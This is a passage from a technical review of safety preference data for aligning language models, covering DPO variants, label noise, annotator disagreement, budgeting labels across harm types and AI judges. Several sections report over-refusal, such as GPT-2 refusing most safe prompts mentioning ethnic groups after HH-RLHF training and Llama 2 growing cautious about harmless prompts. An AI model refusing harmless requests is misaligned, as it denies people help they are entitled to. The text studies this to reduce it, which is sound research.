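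| Measure | Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Harmful responses | Sorting only | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Harmful responses | Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| Jailbreak success | Standard DPO | 33.6% | 48.0% | 30.8% |
| Jailbreak success | Staged-Competence | 22.7% | 31.2% | 8.8% |
| Over-refusal | Standard DPO | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
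| Over-refusal | Staged-Competence | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

Staged-Competence lowered the average harmful response rate from 23.5% to 9.9%, while sorting alone lowered it to 19.3%, so most of the gain came from the other parts of the method. Staged-Competence also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. When training started from models that still had their original safety training, standard DPO already kept harmful responses between 0% and 6.7% on every test, which left little to improve.

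When trained on a random 75% of each difficulty group, Staged-Competence had a lower harmful response rate than standard DPO on the full dataset for both models tested, at 10.3% against 23.6% for LLaMA and 16.1% against 32.9% for Qwen. With 50%, it still did better for LLaMA, but Qwen's rate rose to 46.0%. Because the subsets were random, a developer could in principle buy 25% fewer labels and expect a similar result, which isn't true of most filtering experiments. But each result comes from one training run, and the published comparison doesn't include standard DPO on 75% of the data, which might also have done well.

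Kumar and colleagues also built a larger dataset from individual safety verdicts in *BeaverTails*, by pairing safe responses with unsafe responses to the same prompt. Ten verdicts can make 25 pairs this way if five responses are safe and five are unsafe. But with 45,175 pairs, about four times as many as before, standard DPO left LLaMA with a harmful response rate of 72.2%. They suspect that these pairs were noisier. The pairs also covered only 4,617 prompts, so many shared a prompt.

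### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check every response against 14 categories of harm and to call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

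The helpfulness labels train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness labels and the safety verdicts train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response in a pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. Suppose the model scores a precise poisoning recipe at −1 and a vague one at −2. The order is right, so the comparison term is only 0.31, but the verdict terms are 1.31 and 2.13 because both scores are on the safe side of zero. Scores of 2 and 1 keep the same gap and reduce the verdict terms to 0.13 and 0.31. The verdicts therefore supply the absolute standard that comparisons lack.

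During reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to maximise reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The weight on cost rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. After three rounds, each with new labels, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Training on combined preferences improved helpfulness but improved harmlessness much less.

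Ji and colleagues later compared the two kinds of label on three models. Models trained with separate labels beat their starting points on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons, compared with 86.1% to 88.6% for models trained with combined labels. But they used a different training algorithm for each kind of label, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Separate labels also cost more, because each pair needs two comparisons and two verdicts, while a combined preference needs one judgement. Dai and colleagues compared the methods on the same responses rather than at the same cost.

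One cheaper option is to use a single question that ranks one criterion above the other. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) prompts a model to choose the more harmless response, and to choose the more helpful one only if they are equally harmless. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset of requests that include images, keeps the harmlessness and helpfulness labels separate but gets them from a model, which judges every pair of responses twice, once in each order.

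### What HH-RLHF contains

Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's crowdworkers no definition of harm because they wanted varied data. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the resulting harmlessness prompts into ten main topics: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant questions. Slurs and words about crime were especially frequent. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels, so training gives these conversations equal weight.

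The team then read 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that workers had preferred as less harmful:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained the harm.
- 44.5% were unhelpful, with nonsense, repeated questions or requests for more information.
- 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

Only one person read each conversation, so the shares are approximate. Even so, a model trained on these comparisons has few examples of good refusals and many of confused answers.

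Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the data with DPO. Refusals of harmful XSTest prompts rose from under 2% to between 44% and 63%, but refusals of safe ones also rose, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% of those that mentioned "older" people. The team detected refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some answers counted as refusals may have only shown confusion. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, which may teach a model to treat the words as signs of harm.

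When the team removed every conversation whose prompt named such a group, refusals of safe prompts fell for two of the three models, and refusals of harmful prompts fell for all three. Adding labelled comparisons in which a harmless question about each group gets a proper answer might prevent the drop in refusals of harmful prompts, but the team didn't test this.

### Choosing pairs by their safety gap

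A developer who can score responses before labelling can look for pairs that differ in safety. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to choose training pairs without human labels. The model writes several responses to a prompt that targets its current weaknesses, and two other models score them for safety and helpfulness. If the scores vary enough, the method sorts the responses by helpfulness and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. It keeps a pair if the two responses differ by more than 0.1 on either score.

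The rule always marks the more helpful response as preferred, even when it is harmful. If a poisoning recipe scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.95, the rule keeps the pair and marks the recipe as preferred. Safety is handled separately, through a margin in a multi-objective version of DPO that gives safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness 0.01. Ordinary DPO, which lacks this margin, would teach the model to give the recipe.

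On prompts designed to cause harm, the resulting models scored 17.1% better for safety and 6.75% worse for helpfulness than models trained on about 70,000 PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. They used 6 to 11 times less data. But the two datasets differed in their prompts, responses and source of labels, so the result doesn't show how much the gap rule contributed. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the team had removed their earlier safety training.

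*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) uses a stricter rule: the preferred response must be safer than the other by a minimum margin and must also meet an absolute safety standard, which excludes pairs where both responses are harmful. A developer could apply both conditions using a model's scores before buying human labels. Like other rules that favour easy pairs, this one would skip borderline cases. It would also miss any harm that the scoring model doesn't detect.

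### Harmless requests that look harmful

Suppose one response to the dog owner's question lists poisonous household substances and the other refuses to answer. Both are safe, so a filter that requires the rejected response to be unsafe removes the pair. A labeller who has to choose the safer response might pick the refusal. For requests like this, the labeller should choose the more helpful response.

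Without such examples, more safety data can make a model worse at harmless requests. As Meta increased the share of safety data for *Llama 2* (2023), the model grew more cautious about safe prompts with sensitive words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan". *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports the same problem in a reward model trained only on provocative questions, which often mistook helpfulness for harm.

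A small number of well-chosen examples may be enough to reduce over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the phrases in harmful training prompts that set off refusals and used them to write 248 harmless examples. These reduced over-refusal more than about 22,000 general instructions did. The models learned by imitating answers, so the numbers may differ for models trained on comparisons.

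Filtering can easily discard the most useful examples. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model answered harmless prompts that resembled attacks four times each, and the method kept a prompt only if at least one answer was not a refusal. The model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of being refused, fewer than 0.1% would have four refusals, but the method discarded 9%. The model refuses these prompts most consistently, and a person could write or approve an answer to each.

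Published training mixes vary widely in their ratio of harmful to harmless prompts, and there is no standard one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses equal numbers of each, and about 10% of the harmless prompts look harmful. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses two harmless examples for every harmful one. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier work, a mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to around 95% of toxic prompts.

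### Dividing labels among types of harm

Choosing every pair to label by a single uncertainty score can leave some harm categories with almost no labels. Suppose a developer has 100,000 unlabelled pairs, can label 10,000, and picks those with predicted probabilities closest to one half. The table uses invented numbers to compare this method with random sampling and with reserving labels for each category.

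| Type of request | Pairs in pool | Uncertainty score | Random sampling | Reserved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and hate | 40,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Common crimes | 35,000 | 1,750 | 3,500 | 2,000 |
| Harmless but looks harmful | 5,000 | 200 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Malware | 3,000 | 30 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Mass-casualty weapons | 2,000 | 20 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Plainly harmless | 15,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

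Here the model's rankings of insult pairs are uncertain, so insults get 80% of the labels. Its rankings of nearly all the weapons pairs have high confidence, so only 20 of those pairs get a label. If those high-confidence rankings are wrong, the developer has almost no way to find out.

The reserved labels come from a simple calculation. Let $w_j$ be how much the developer cares about errors in category $j$, taking account of both their frequency and their severity. If the error in each category is proportional to $1/n_j$, where $n_j$ is its number of labels, the lowest total of $w_j/n_j$ for a budget of $N$ comes from

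$$n_j = N\,\frac{\sqrt{w_j}}{\sum_k \sqrt{w_k}}$$

A category that matters four times as much therefore gets twice as many labels. The table uses weights of 4, 16, 25, 9, 9 and 9, from top to bottom. With these weights, random sampling gives about 3.4 times as much total error as reserving labels. The weights are value judgements, and a developer who cared less about over-refusal would move some of its labels to other categories.

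The calculation assumes that labels in one category teach the model nothing about another, which is too pessimistic. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a harmful response rate of 29.7% after standard DPO, compared with 16.5% for the others. Staged-Competence reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4% without any extra labels. The rate for malware, which made up 2.1% of the training prompts, fell from 24.2% to 3.8%, but the rate for unqualified professional advice, which made up 1.3%, was still 18.7%. A developer could reserve fewer labels for each category at first, test each category separately, and use later batches for the categories where errors remain.

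The developer has to sort an unlabelled pool by type of harm before reserving labels for each type. Ji and colleagues use 19 categories and three levels of severity, from minor harm that people recover from without help to severe harm that affects whole groups and needs a national response. Some categories overlap, such as economic crime and white-collar crime, so a developer might reserve labels for them jointly. A classifier trained on these labels found only 64% of the severe cases. If a developer relied on it to fill the reserve for severe harms, about a third of the severe pairs would stay in the general pool. Checking a random sample from each category can reveal some of these mistakes. If the pool contains too few severe cases, the developer can have a model write more, as Ji and colleagues did for every category and level of severity.

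## Label errors and disagreement on hard safety comparisons

Reserving part of the budget for a neglected type of harm helps only if labellers judge those comparisons correctly. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. One response advises against it and suggests a bus, while the other suggests trying to drive first, as a test. The labeller preferred the test drive. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, give this as an example of a wrong label. A developer who spotted the error could reverse the label, but many other surprising labels have causes that reversing won't fix.

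### Four causes of an unexpected label

| Cause | Example | What ten more labels would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A labeller misreads the question and picks the poisoning recipe over the refusal | Nearly everyone picks the refusal | A second label |
| Near tie | Two considerate refusals differ only in wording | An even split, with weak preferences | Usually none, because either response will do |
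| Unclear policy | A dog owner asks which household substances are poisonous, and the guidelines don't cover the case | A split that shrinks once the guidelines do | A clearer rule |
| Difference of values | A user asks about physically disciplining a pet; one response gives methods and the other objects | A split that remains when everyone understands the rule | A decision by the developer |

Collecting extra labels for the same comparison exposes a labeller's mistake, but labellers can also disagree because the responses are nearly tied, the policy is unclear or their values differ. Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response helps identify near ties. To tell an unclear policy from a difference of values, the developer has to write a rule for the case and see whether labellers still disagree.

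HH-RLHF may have had an unusual source of label errors. Its workers were supposed to mark the *more* harmful response, and a worker who briefly forgot this would have reversed the label.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree. They used two general datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. The team read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair.

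Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Safety was a factor mainly in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. In that dataset, 16% of disputes involved safety concerns and 20% were about which of two refusals was better. Only about 5% of disputes in each dataset were about whether to comply or refuse.

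Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. However, they inferred the causes from the text of each pair and had no category for labellers who clicked the wrong response, so their study can't show how often that happens.

### Near ties and the errors that cluster on them

Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 45% of labels contradict the underlying order at a reward gap of 0.2, but only about 5% do at a gap of 3. Favouring near ties because their labels are informative therefore also yields more labels that contradict this order.

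Suppose a pool has 9,000 pairs with a gap of 3 and 1,000 pairs with a gap of 0.2. If the developer labels 1,000 pairs at random, about 9% of the labels contradict the underlying order. If the developer uses uncertainty sampling, it picks the 1,000 pairs with a gap of 0.2, and 45% of the labels contradict the order.

The information formula already accounts for these contrary labels, and confusing two refusals of nearly equal quality does little harm. Errors that the formula leaves out, such as misread guidelines, do cause problems, and they are also likely to be most frequent on hard pairs.

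For example, suppose half the pairs in a pool are hard and half are easy. A careful labeller prefers the better response 55% of the time on hard pairs and 95% of the time on easy pairs. Labellers also reverse 20% of all labels by mistake. These mistakes may be spread evenly across all pairs, or they may all fall on the hard pairs, which then have an error rate of 40%. The table shows the total information from 1,000 labels, calculated with the version of the formula that allows for labelling errors and assuming a feature difference of size 1 for every pair.

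| Where the errors fall | 1,000 random pairs | 1,000 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every pair | 47 | 89 |
| 40% on hard pairs, none on easy pairs | 29 | 10 |

Choosing hard pairs gives almost twice as much information as random sampling when errors are spread evenly, but about a third as much when the same number of errors is concentrated on hard pairs. Concentrating the errors hurts random sampling less because half of its labels are then free of mistakes, whereas the share of wrong labels among hard pairs rises from 20% to 40%.

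An error rate above 50% is worse still, because buying more labels then only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. This could happen if unclear guidelines led 70% of labellers to prefer the response that refuses the dog owner's harmless question.

Experiments that add errors at random can make noise look less harmful than it is. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed a random 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Because guessing is right half the time, a model can keep most of its best accuracy and still do little better than chance. The 79% figure was for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, it was right only about 55% of the time after the labels were reversed.

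### Estimates of label noise in safety data

Published estimates of label noise vary widely, largely because they measure different things. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97% of HH-RLHF is noisy, compared with 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The estimates come from Cleanlab, which flags labels that contradict a trained classifier's predictions. The paper reports no human check of the flagged labels.

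The two estimates probably aren't comparable. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 samples, twice the 160,800 pairs in the training set. This suggests that the classifier was given each response alone and had to predict whether a labeller had preferred it. That is often impossible, because a harmful response can be preferred to a worse one and a good refusal can be rejected for a better one. The estimate for SHP, a set of Reddit comments that also relies on comparisons, was 47.77%, close to the error rate of guessing.

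PKU-SafeRLHF includes a severity rating for each response, which a classifier can predict without seeing the other response. Pan and colleagues used these ratings in their experiments. If they also used them for the low estimate, that estimate does not apply to the dataset's comparisons. Much of the 38.97% may be correct labels that make sense only to someone who sees both responses.

Song and colleagues judged whole comparisons instead. Their audit works as follows:

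1. For each pair, find the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
2. Ask a language model which response the labeller preferred, and record the probability it gives to the actual label.
3. Repeat the question with one of the similar pairs and its label as an example, and average the change in log-probability over all 15.
4. Compare this average with those of the similar pairs, and flag the pair if it is unusually low or unusually high.
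5. Show each flagged pair to a stronger model, the arbitrator, next to the similar pair that contradicts it most.

A large fall in probability means the label conflicts with how people labelled similar pairs. A large rise usually means the probability started very low.

The team flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to arbitrate. Gemini judged the label wrong in 31.5% of flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. At the random rate, the whole test set would contain nearly 1,600 wrong labels, with only about 140 of them in the flagged pairs.

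Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same flagged pairs, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48%. Gemini found a wrong label in 38% of the pairs it judged, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Independent verdicts at these rates would agree 33% of the time, so the actual agreement is not far above chance. Gemini found 191 errors, but all three arbitrators confirmed only 38. Agreement might be higher on ordinary pairs, because the audit selects contentious ones.

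The arbitrators' instructions also put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, a rule the original workers never had. Bai and colleagues gave those workers no definition of harm. Some of the 18.4% may therefore reflect a different labeling policy rather than mistakes.

People disagree about borderline safety cases too, even with shared guidelines. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to recognise harmful prompts, then selected the prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, much as uncertainty sampling would. Six students, who had practised on the same 30 prompts, labelled the selection. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled. If the students called half of the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would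 mean that two of them agreed 77.5% of the time.

The students' labels differed from the dataset's original labels on 27.5% of prompts. Labels changed from safe to harmful on 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, and on 7.0% of the others. These labels are for single prompts, so the kappa doesn't transfer directly to comparisons. Comparing two responses can be easier than labeling a single prompt if one response is plainly worse, or harder if both are borderline.

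### What wrong labels do to training

A wrong label on an easy pair affects an update much more than a correct one does. When the model scores a refusal 3 points above a poisoning recipe, one wrong label shrinks that gap about as much as 20 correct labels widen it. If labellers mislabel 5% of such pairs, the two effects cancel at a gap of about 3, so the model still ranks the refusal first but becomes no more confident.

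A model can learn to contradict wrong labels if enough of the other labels conflict with them. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on 160,490 pairs from HH-RLHF. Gemini checked only the flagged pairs and their neighbours, and found 3,869 wrong labels. After 1,200 steps, the model's preferences matched the labels on 71% of a clean sample but on only 41% of the wrongly labelled pairs, because it had mostly learned the opposite of the wrong labels from the rest of the data. The conflict started early, when the two groups' losses were still almost equal. Between steps 100 and 600, training moved the model in a direction that opposed 57% of the wrongly labelled pairs and 37% of the clean ones.

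Selection can remove this protection. The wrong labels that Gemini found made up only 2.4% of the data, but Deng and colleagues trained their model exclusively on comparisons with strongly negative gaps, and its answers got worse. A rule that selects pairs whose labels are likely to contradict the current model could cause the same problem if most of the contradictions are labelling errors.

Cleaning the training set brought small gains. Accuracy on the full test set was 68.45% with the original data, 68.76% after deleting the confirmed errors, and 68.96% after reversing most of them and deleting the rest. But another run with reversed labels reached only 68.55%, so these results don't show whether reversing is better than deleting. Deleting nearly all the flagged pairs, without an arbitrator, gave 68.79%. Reversing them all would probably have done harm, because Gemini judged only about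 a third of the flagged labels wrong. Selective DPO's label-flipping test has the same weakness.

The clearest gain came on 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed. Song and colleagues repeated the last part of training five times with each version of the data. Average accuracy on these pairs was 71.9% with the repaired data and 68.3% with the original. Because Gemini corrected labels in both the training and test data, some of this gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

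### Correcting labels during training

Label smoothing changes the loss instead of the data. The developer assumes that every label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and minimises

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)$$

where $g$ is the model's reward gap in favour of the labelled response. The loss is lowest at $g = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Beyond this point, a label no longer pushes the gap upwards.

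Smoothed DPO assumes the same error rate for comparing a refusal with a poisoning recipe as for comparing two answers to a borderline question, so it doesn't address errors that cluster on hard pairs. In tests reported in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), smoothed DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 combinations of model and test set.

PLC-DPO, short for posterior label correction, estimates for each pair whether the label is right, reversed or close to a tie:

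1. Calculate the implicit reward gap $g$ and standardise it. The result, $z$, is the number of standard deviations by which $g$ lies above or below its recent average.
2. Score the three possibilities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{right:}&\quad \log a_{\text{right}} + z/\tau_1\\
\text{reversed:}&\quad \log a_{\text{reversed}} - z/\tau_1\\
\text{tie:}&\quad \log a_{\text{tie}} - |z|/\tau_2
\end{aligned}$$

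3. Convert the scores to weights that add up to one.
4. Use these weights to mix the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the gap towards zero.

The constants $a$ are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how quickly the scores change with $z$. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and later the correction gets stronger for pairs where one possibility clearly dominates.

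With equal starting weights and both $\tau$ values at 1, a pair with $z=-2$ gets a weight of 0.96 for "reversed", so the correction works almost entirely against the label. At $z=0$ the three weights are equal, and the method falls back on ordinary DPO. "Tie" can have the largest weight only if its starting weight is larger than the others.

Across 57 combinations of training data, model and test set, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. On prompts from HH-RLHF, its win rate was 46% for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 50% at 2.7 billion and 65% at 7 billion.

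For safety training, the main danger of PLC-DPO is that it gives the model's preference more weight than the label. If the current model firmly prefers the poisoning recipe, an expert's correct label produces a strongly negative $z$, and the method trains against that label.

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, relies on similar examples as well as the model's own prediction. It trains a reward model on labels for single responses and uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. One collection holds the labelled responses and the other holds the reward model's predictions. Matching label $i$ to prediction $j$ costs

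$$C_{ij} = \|v_i - v_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $v$ is a response's embedding, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ is the loss between them. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar and the prediction agrees with the label.

Suppose labellers mark nine of ten nearly identical refusals as safe and the tenth as unsafe by mistake. SelectiveRM can match the mistaken label to a similar response that the model predicts is safe, which gives a high loss, or to a very different response that the model predicts is unsafe, which gives a large distance. It matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the data and leaves out the labels with the highest combined loss and distance, so it probably excludes this one from the update.

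To test SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues reversed labels in PKU-SafeRLHF at a rate of 20%. The method reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, the lowest of any method tested. The team then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Qwen's share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a test of toxic content. The judge counted refusals as safe, and the team reports no test of over-refusal.

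SelectiveRM is suited to scattered reversals because each wrong label stands out among correct ones. But if labellers misunderstand the policy for a whole type of question, their wrong labels agree and the method may keep them all. A correct label can also stand out. The dog owner's question resembles many poisoning requests, so a "safe" label on a helpful answer to it might look like a mistake. The results also depend on $\kappa$, which Pan and colleagues set to one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate. On HH-RLHF, that would mean leaving out 39% of the labels.

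*SAFER* provides some evidence for removing much less. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a reward model's internal activity into separate features, to find features related to safety. It then scores each comparison by how much more strongly the preferred response activates those features than the rejected one does. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs gave the best safety results, and removing more made them worse. This may be because the most suspicious pairs are mostly errors, while those further down the list include more correct labels on hard cases. The audit by Song and colleagues found a similar pattern, with Gemini confirming errors in 53% of the 100 most suspicious pairs but only 43% of all 450.

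### Discarding, softening or relabelling disputed pairs

Discarding disputed comparisons can remove the cases from which a model learns where the boundary lies. Adversarial prompts made up 70.1% of those that Ferrao and colleagues' classifiers were unsure about. A filter that dropped such prompts would therefore remove many disguised attacks.

Song and colleagues guard against a related loss by never deleting prompts that are among the closest neighbours of very few others. This rule protected 2,409 prompts in HH-RLHF, of which only 39 had a confirmed error. But it protects only unusual prompts, so it doesn't cover the many disputed questions that are common.

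A developer could instead keep a disputed pair and give it a soft label, which records the share of labellers who preferred each response. If three out of four prefer response A, the training target is a 75% probability for A, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on majority labels and another on each annotator's label separately, which has much the same effect as training on soft labels. Accuracy was slightly lower with separate labels, at 64.8% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 67.8% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. The size of the predicted reward gap between the two responses didn't help identify disputed pairs with either kind of training. This isn't surprising, because a gap near zero can mean that everyone finds the responses equal or that each has strong supporters.

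They also trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each response, so that a high variance marks a response people disagree about. Its accuracy was 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2, about the same as with majority labels. Given one disputed and one agreed pair, it picked out the disputed one 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than an ordinary reward model but too weak to find disputes reliably. They didn't train a language model with it, so its effect on harmful answers is unknown.

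Soft labels work better for near ties than for unclear policies. A gap of zero is correct for two equally good refusals. But if half the labellers think the dog owner should get an answer and half think the model should refuse, a gap of zero doesn't teach the model which to do.

When annotators in MultiPref disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. A developer who used this judge to settle such disagreements would be adopting a lenient policy by default.

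Relabelling disputed pairs under a clearer policy addresses the cause of disagreement more directly. Dai and colleagues found that labellers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which suggests that a clearer question helps. The closest test on borderline cases comes from Ferrao and colleagues, whose students followed written guidelines and wrote one sentence about what each user wanted before giving a label. The team then trained the same classifier separately on the original and new labels for the same prompts. Average F1, a score that falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the new ones, and 0.822 when the classifier also learned the stated intents.

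These gains are small, and the change of labellers could explain them just as well as the change of instructions. The students still disagreed considerably (kappa 0.55) after shared practice and written guidelines. The sentences about intent may be more useful for finding out why labellers disagree. Labellers who describe different intents understood the request differently, while those who describe the same intent but give different labels disagree about the rule or about values.

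Some disputes will remain after the developer clarifies the rule, and the developer must then choose whose view to follow. Zhang and colleagues mention the policy of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should. This policy always gives a definite answer, but it leads to more refusals as more people label each request. Suppose each labeller independently objects to 10% of harmless requests. The model would learn to refuse 10% of them with one labeller and 34% with four. Requiring objections from at least two of the four would reduce this to 5%, but the model would then answer harmful requests that only one labeller had recognised as harmful.

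## Dividing the budget among experts, repeated labels and AI labels

A second label for a pair usually costs as much as a first label for a new one. To see what the repeated label adds, suppose three annotators label a pair independently, each is right with probability $p$, and the developer keeps the majority label. It is right if at least two of them are right, which has probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

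| One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Labeling the same pair repeatedly barely helps when the two responses are nearly tied. A single label on such a pair may be right only 55% of the time, and raising that to 75% takes about 45 labels.

For training, labeling new pairs is usually better than repeating labels on the same pairs. *CoAct* gives a bound in which $N$ labels with a random error rate $\varepsilon$ count as $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ correct ones. By this measure, 3,000 labels that are 75% accurate count as 750 correct labels if each goes to a different pair, but as about 470 if they are used for three-label majority votes on 1,000 pairs.

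Labeling each pair several times makes more sense when the pairs are expensive to produce, for example because a specialist has to write each prompt. If labels are 75% accurate, three votes per pair are better than one once producing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label. Repeated labels also make sense for a test set, where a wrong label distorts every later measurement.

### When labellers share a mistake

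The majority-vote formula assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Unclear guidelines can break this assumption. If they lead 70% of annotators to the wrong answer, a single label is right 30% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right only 22% of the time.

AI judges share many mistakes too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate, counting a judgement as an error if it contradicts the dataset's label. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes carry as much statistical information as

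$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten open-weight judges on RewardBench the correlation was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. The table shows results on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Equivalent independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 65% | 2.3 | 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 1.8 | 65% |
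| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 1.4 | 68% |
| All six commercial models | 68% | 2.0 | 67% |
| All eleven models | 67% | 3.1 | 71% |

Three independent judges, each 71% accurate, would reach 80% by majority vote. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 68%, slightly below their average. With 300 pairs, that small drop could be due to chance, but the gap from 80% is too large to be. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the dataset, since good judges would all contradict a wrong label.

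Buying judges from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. On RewardBench, commercial judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. Hossain and colleagues report their lowest between-group correlation, 0.07, for commercial and open-weight judges on RewardBench. They didn't test people, but a human label may add more than another vote from a similar model.

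### Sending likely errors to people

A developer can let an AI label the whole pool and pay people to check only the labels that look doubtful. The main difficulty is finding those labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, used a reward model to do it:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a written description of the task and the criteria.
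2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label. Labels with weak or negative support are the most likely to be wrong.
4. Where the reward model contradicts a label most strongly, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs in the neighbouring part of the ranking.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with enough support. The process then returns to step 3.

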